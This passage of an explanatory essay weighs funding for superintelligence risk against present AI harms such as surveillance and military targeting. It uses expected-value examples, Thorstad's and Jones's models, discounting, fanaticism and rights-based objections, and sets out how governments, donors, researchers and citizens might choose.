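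The survey gives some basis for the 5%, but the "hundredth" is a guess. If doubling the money removed only a ten-thousandth of a 5% risk, the second project would barely break even, and it would fall far short for someone who put the risk at 0.1%. Arguments about priorities usually focus on how likely a catastrophe is, but people are at least as uncertain about whether more money would prevent it.

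### If the effort might backfire

The example also assumes that the second project cannot do harm. In reality, research that makes AI more reliable might speed up its development, and a frightening warning might persuade a government to race for superintelligence. Suppose the project either lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million or raises it by the same amount. If the two are equally likely, its expected value is zero. If the chances are 55 to 45 in favour of helping, it is worth

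$$(0.55-0.45)\times 8{,}000=800\ \text{lives}$$

At 51 to 49 it is worth only 160, less than the first project, and the two are equal at 51.25 to 48.75. A small change in confidence about whether the project helps can therefore reverse the ranking, even if estimates of the danger from superintelligence stay the same.

Work on present harms can backfire too. A rule that makes facial recognition more accurate might persuade more police forces to buy it. But campaigners can often see the effects within a few years and correct the rule, whereas someone trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe may never learn whether they helped.

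### Counting people who do not exist yet

So far the example counts only people alive now, but longtermists would also count everyone who might live later. Strong longtermism, the view that the far future usually matters most, relies on the premise that this number could be vast. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) considers several estimates, including ten billion lives a century for another million years, or 100 trillion lives. On that estimate, the second project would save about 100 million lives in expectation.

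The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such sums are badly inflated. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he accepts for the sake of argument that more happy lives make the world better, then corrects the arithmetic.

He first criticizes a calculation by Bostrom. If people could live on Earth for another billion years, the future might hold 10<sup>16</sup> lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives. That reduction is larger than it sounds, because it applies to the total risk over ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, people would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put the risk in this century at 15% to 20%, and nobody alive now can control the risk in most later centuries.

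Thorstad also objects that saving people from one danger leaves them exposed to the others. If the risk of extinction is *r* in every later century, and each century would hold *N* lives, the expected number of future lives is

$$N\left[(1-r)+(1-r)^2+(1-r)^3+\dots\right]=N\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% a century, this comes to only four centuries' worth of people. Thorstad's third correction is that demographers do not expect the population to stay as large as the Earth could support. He cites a projection by Geruso and Spears in which no more than 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born if fertility settles at a low level.

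Applied to the invented project, his corrections give the following results.

| Assumption | Future lives at stake | Lives the second project saves in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | None | 8,000 |
| Fertility stays low | At most 30 billion | At most 38,000 |
| 20% risk of extinction in each later century | 40 billion | 48,000 |
| 1% risk in each later century | About 1 trillion | About 1 million |
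| No further risk for a million years | 100 trillion | About 100 million |

The corrections remove most of the astronomical value, but they do not put the first project ahead, because 8 billion living people are still at stake. The corrections matter more when the money achieves less. By one published estimate, a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes would cost no more than $1,600 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes a 20% risk in every century and a programme that reduces only this century's risk, and gets a cost per year of life that could be as low as $250 or as high as $3.1 million. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

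People who think the world is very dangerous have, oddly, less reason to expect a huge benefit from removing one danger. They can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Superintelligence might make that true, if a system that did as people wished could help them prevent wars and pandemics for good. But this is a large additional claim, and the case for astronomical stakes depends on it.

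Counting future people doesn't always favour work on superintelligence. If surveillance could help make a dictatorship permanent, that surveillance threatens everyone who would live under it. If few people will be born anyway, a large war matters more relative to extinction. Thorstad cites research suggesting that wars and famines could change the number of future lives by a tenth to a hundredth as much as extinction would.

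### Discounting the future

Governments usually give less weight to costs and benefits the later they come. American agencies have used yearly discount rates of between 2% and 7%, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* At 3%, a life saved a century from now counts for about a nineteenth as much as one saved today, and at 7% it counts for less than an eight-hundredth.

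People discount future benefits partly because money can earn a return in the meantime. That justifies discounting money, but it does not obviously apply to lives. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. A death from a leaking waste dump is just as bad if the dump leaks in 2126 as if it leaks today. It is reasonable to give a distant benefit less weight because something else may wipe people out first, but Thorstad's calculation already does that, and adding a discount rate for the same reason would count that risk twice.

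This dispute matters little for superintelligence if the short forecasts are right. Even at a discount rate of 7% a year, 8,000 lives saved ten years from now count for about 4,070 today, far more than the first project's 200. Discounting is a strong reply to people who rely on the far future, but it does little to answer those who fear that they and their children will die within a decade.

### Tiny probabilities

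Many people would refuse to let 200 people die for a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, even if taking that chance would save more lives in expectation. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's argument gives a similar case, in which someone spends $1 billion on aligning superintelligence for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the money could almost certainly help many people. Critics call it fanatical to accept any odds, however low, if the stakes are high enough.

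If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, that $1 billion saves 80,000 people in expectation. Saving a life in poor countries costs about $5,000, according to 80,000 Hours, so in principle the same sum could save 200,000 people there, though the cost per life would rise as charities used up the best opportunities. In this case, spending the money on superintelligence risk does more good only if future people count too.

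Greaves and MacAskill take the objection seriously, but reply that rejecting such bets also leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. Suppose a man would give up the certainty of saving 1,000 people for a 99% chance of saving a million. He would presumably also give that up for a 98% chance of saving a billion. If he keeps accepting slightly worse odds for vastly larger benefits, he ends up with a tiny chance of an unimaginably large benefit. To avoid that, at some point he has to refuse a slightly lower chance of a benefit a thousand times greater.

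People often confuse the probability of a catastrophe with the probability that one contribution prevents it. Price replies to the charge of fanaticism that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is true of the probability of disaster, but the one-in-a-million figure in the example is the reduction in risk from a single grant. A hundred thousand similar grants might together remove ten percentage points of risk, if each reduced it by the same amount. A single vote is also very unlikely to decide an election, but few people call voting fanatical. The charge is therefore stronger against a donor's speculative project than against a government dealing with a risk of several per cent.

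### How strong does the evidence have to be?

Under Price's "Big bang, low bar" rule, the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence people need to take it seriously. He defends the rule by comparing how emergency rooms and criminal courts deal with error. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart-attack patients because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is far worse. Criminal courts accept letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one.

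Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people. Engineers had warned that its seals could fail in the cold, but NASA officials challenged them and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, whereas engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that could kill everyone.

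Thorstad thinks the unprecedented political concern about existential risk from AI needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that the leading arguments fall short.

They can both be right, because taking a danger seriously can mean anything from paying a few researchers to banning an industry. Investigating a danger costs little, so weak evidence can justify it. A measure that would jail innocent people or give the state permanent new powers needs much stronger evidence, as a criminal conviction does. Price is right that a confident dismissal of superintelligence risk would require very good evidence, but his principle doesn't determine how much to spend or whether a particular measure would work.

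Weak evidence that a remedy works should also reduce its estimated value. If a donor thinks the second project has only a one-in-ten chance of working as its designers hope, and otherwise does nothing, its value falls from 8,000 lives to 800. 80,000 Hours recommends starting by assuming that a project isn't very effective, and becoming more optimistic only as far as the evidence allows. The same caution applies to work on surveillance, since nobody has measured how much harm surveillance does, let alone how much of that harm a given campaign prevents.

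### How much would be worth spending?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) leaves out future generations and asks what people alive today should be willing to pay to reduce that risk. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people. American officials value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

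In his main scenario, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone after ten years. No amount of money could remove more than half of that risk. Spending a year's output would remove half of the removable part, and each further dollar would do less than the last. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for the decade, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. If people also cared about a future generation the size of the present one, the best level of spending would rise to 29.5% of output.

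Those are extraordinary amounts. Even 1% of American output is close to $300 billion, or roughly 160 times what AI safety funders worldwide expect to give in 2026. But the result depends on the money working. In a simplified version of the model, the best amount to spend is nothing at all if

$$\xi\times T\times W<1$$

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, *T* is the number of years in which to spend, and *W* is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a share of a year's output. In the main scenario their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the optimal spending in Jones's model would be zero. It would also be zero if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

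Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. The average deserves little weight because he treated every value of *ξ* from 0 to 99% as equally likely. This assumes that spending a year's output would, on average, eliminate about half of the removable risk, and nobody has evidence for that. The model also assumes that spending can't make matters worse. A more robust conclusion is that a selfish person with no interest in the far future could still want much more spent on safety, if someone knew how to spend it well.

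However, Jones's method does not rank the dangers against each other. If each life is valued at $10 million, the first project in the invented example produces $2 billion of benefit at a cost of $10 million. Both projects pass the test easily.

### Harms that cannot be undone

People who put superintelligence first often give irreversibility as their main reason. People can try again after a failed policy or a bad law, but not after extinction, so delaying work on extinction risk could do far more harm than delaying work on a harm that recurs every year. For example, a one-year delay to a project that would save 200 lives a year would lead to 200 deaths, while missing the last chance to make a superintelligence safe could lead to human extinction.

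An estimate of a catastrophe's harm that already counts everyone who would die and everyone who would never be born should not include an extra penalty because the loss is permanent. Irreversibility matters separately when waiting would bring information. A government that delays the release of a powerful model can still release it after finding it harmless, but a government that permits the release cannot reverse it if the model escapes for good. This is a reason to prefer delay even when the two choices look equally good on average.

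Extinction would be irreversible, and it would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. But some present harms are irreversible too, such as the deaths in Minab, and a system for watching everyone may be very hard to dismantle once a government has built it. The permanence of extinction is therefore not a reason to prefer every measure against superintelligence.

### Why a mixture usually makes sense

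The first people to work on a problem can take the easiest opportunities, so later money tends to achieve less. Suppose each doubling of a field's funding does as much good as the last. The best way to divide a fixed total between fields is then in proportion to the good a doubling does in each. If a doubling did nine times as much good for work on superintelligence risk as for work on surveillance and military AI, the best split would be 90 to 10 rather than 100 to 0.

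AI safety funders expect to give roughly 18 times as much in 2026 as the Humanity AI foundations have pledged per year. On this assumption, that balance would be right only if doubling the money for AI safety did about 18 times as much good as doubling the money for present harms. Some people think the ratio is far higher, and others think it is far lower.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) point out in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* that neglectedness intuitively favours extra work only when returns diminish, which is not always the case. If every dollar does as much good as the last, the amount already spent does not affect the value of spending more. In politics, returns can increase for a while. A campaign for a law may achieve nothing until it wins a majority, and the 2024 proposal to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages failed on a tied vote.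 The effort to win one more vote could have been worth more than all the campaign's earlier work.

### Rights and justice

Everything so far assumes that a large enough benefit elsewhere could outweigh the harm of a wrongful arrest. Many people who put present harms first reject that assumption. They think a government that detains an innocent man because an app returned the wrong name has violated his rights and must stop doing so, however much it spends on AI safety.

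This objection is powerful partly because stopping a wrong often takes few resources. Immigration agents could accept a birth certificate as proof of citizenship without taking any researchers away from work on superintelligence. The formula compares ways of spending scarce resources, so it is a poor guide to wrongs that officials could just stop committing.

A related objection is that we should help the people with the strongest individual claims rather than add up small benefits to many people. Suppose the 20,000 deaths in the example occur among a million people in a war zone. The first project lowers each one's chance of dying this year by 1 in 5,000, while the second lowers everyone's chance by one in a million. Each person in the war zone therefore has 200 times as much to gain from the first project as anyone has from the second. Someone who accepts the objection will choose the first,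 even though the second saves 40 times as many lives in total.

The philosopher Emma Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that longtermism conflicts with plausible doubts about adding up different people's claims, because a project to reduce catastrophic risk gives each future person only a very weak claim to help. Each claim is weak because we can be sure of changing so little for any one person, not because future lives are less valuable. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, a moral theory that requires actions to be justifiable to each individual they affect.

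However, this way of thinking doesn't necessarily favour victims of AI. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues that it favours the world's poorest people, whom donors can help a great deal and with high confidence, for example through the Against Malaria Foundation. At $5,000 a life, $10 million could save 2,000 people from malaria, ten times as many as the hypothetical project against a present harm. People who would still choose to fight AI-enabled surveillance must have another reason, usually that someone is committing an injustice.

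A wrong can create duties that a misfortune doesn't. The Pentagon owes the families in Minab an explanation, and arguably compensation, because its missiles hit the school. Preventing more deaths somewhere else would not fulfill that duty, just as a driver who injures a cyclist can't make amends to the cyclist by donating to a hospital. Software companies that sell targeting tools, and officials who rely on them, may also have duties to the families, depending on how much they contributed. These duties are owed to particular people, and the appearance of a larger danger does not reduce them.

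Defenders of work on superintelligence can reasonably reply that the victims of a catastrophe would also be identifiable, since they would include everyone now alive. Their individual claims look weak in the example only because a single grant does so little. If a treaty could cut a 10% risk to 5%, each person would be five percentage points safer, 250 times the benefit the first project offers anyone in the war zone. The companies that build a superintelligence would also be risking the lives of people who never agreed to it, so anyone who objects to police scanning strangers' faces without consent has reason to object to this too.

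Refusing to add up small benefits across people also has a drawback. A city that always helped the person with the most to gain would never fluoridate its water or build safer roads while one resident needed an expensive operation. Most people accept some adding up, but also think nobody may do certain things to an individual, however large the total benefit. On that view, rights rule out some ways of fighting both dangers, and comparing total benefits helps to choose among the rest.

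### Who is choosing?

The same facts can support different choices, because a government, a donor, a researcher and a citizen have different powers and duties.

A government causes some of the present harms itself, and its first duty is to stop the unjust ones. Beyond that, it can fund every programme whose benefits exceed its costs, and need not pick a single cause. Shulman and Thornley apply this cost-benefit test to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They propose American programmes that would cost under $400 billion in total over ten years, and assume these would cut the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million, and discounting at 7% a year for a decade, they put the benefit at $646 billion.

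Most of that money is for preventing pandemics, and only about $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody can check whether a programme has achieved it.

Shulman and Thornley do not want governments to adopt strong longtermism, because it could require extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept those sacrifices. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Their approach fits a democracy better because people would pay mainly for their own protection. But a majority could vote to put a minority under surveillance, so a government must still respect the minority's rights.

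**A donor** is freer to concentrate money in one field. A small donor's gift barely changes a field's total funding, so if the aim is to do the most good in expectation, it makes sense to give it all to the best opportunity that others haven't funded. A billionaire can exhaust the best opportunities in one field, and so has more reason to spread money across several. Donors also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and one who wants to be fairly sure of saving somebody will probably choose malaria nets over both of the invented projects.

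Researchers have to consider what they are good at. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median one. A gap of that size could outweigh the 40-fold advantage of the second project. A statistician who could expose the error rate of a police system may do more good that way than as an average researcher on superintelligence. It also matters who would otherwise do the work. If a laboratory has a hundred good applicants for a safety post and a civil-liberties group has none, joining the group may make more of a difference.

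A citizen rarely has to choose between opposing a present harm and guarding against a catastrophe. Supporting both a warrant rule and a limit on dangerous AI takes little more time than supporting one of them, and the same legislator can vote for both. Citizens also share some responsibility for what their government does. An American has more reason than a Norwegian to ask the Pentagon about Minab, and also has more influence in the country where most leading AI companies operate. A citizen who can attend only one meeting this month might reasonably choose the one about the local police, where a few more people could change the outcome.
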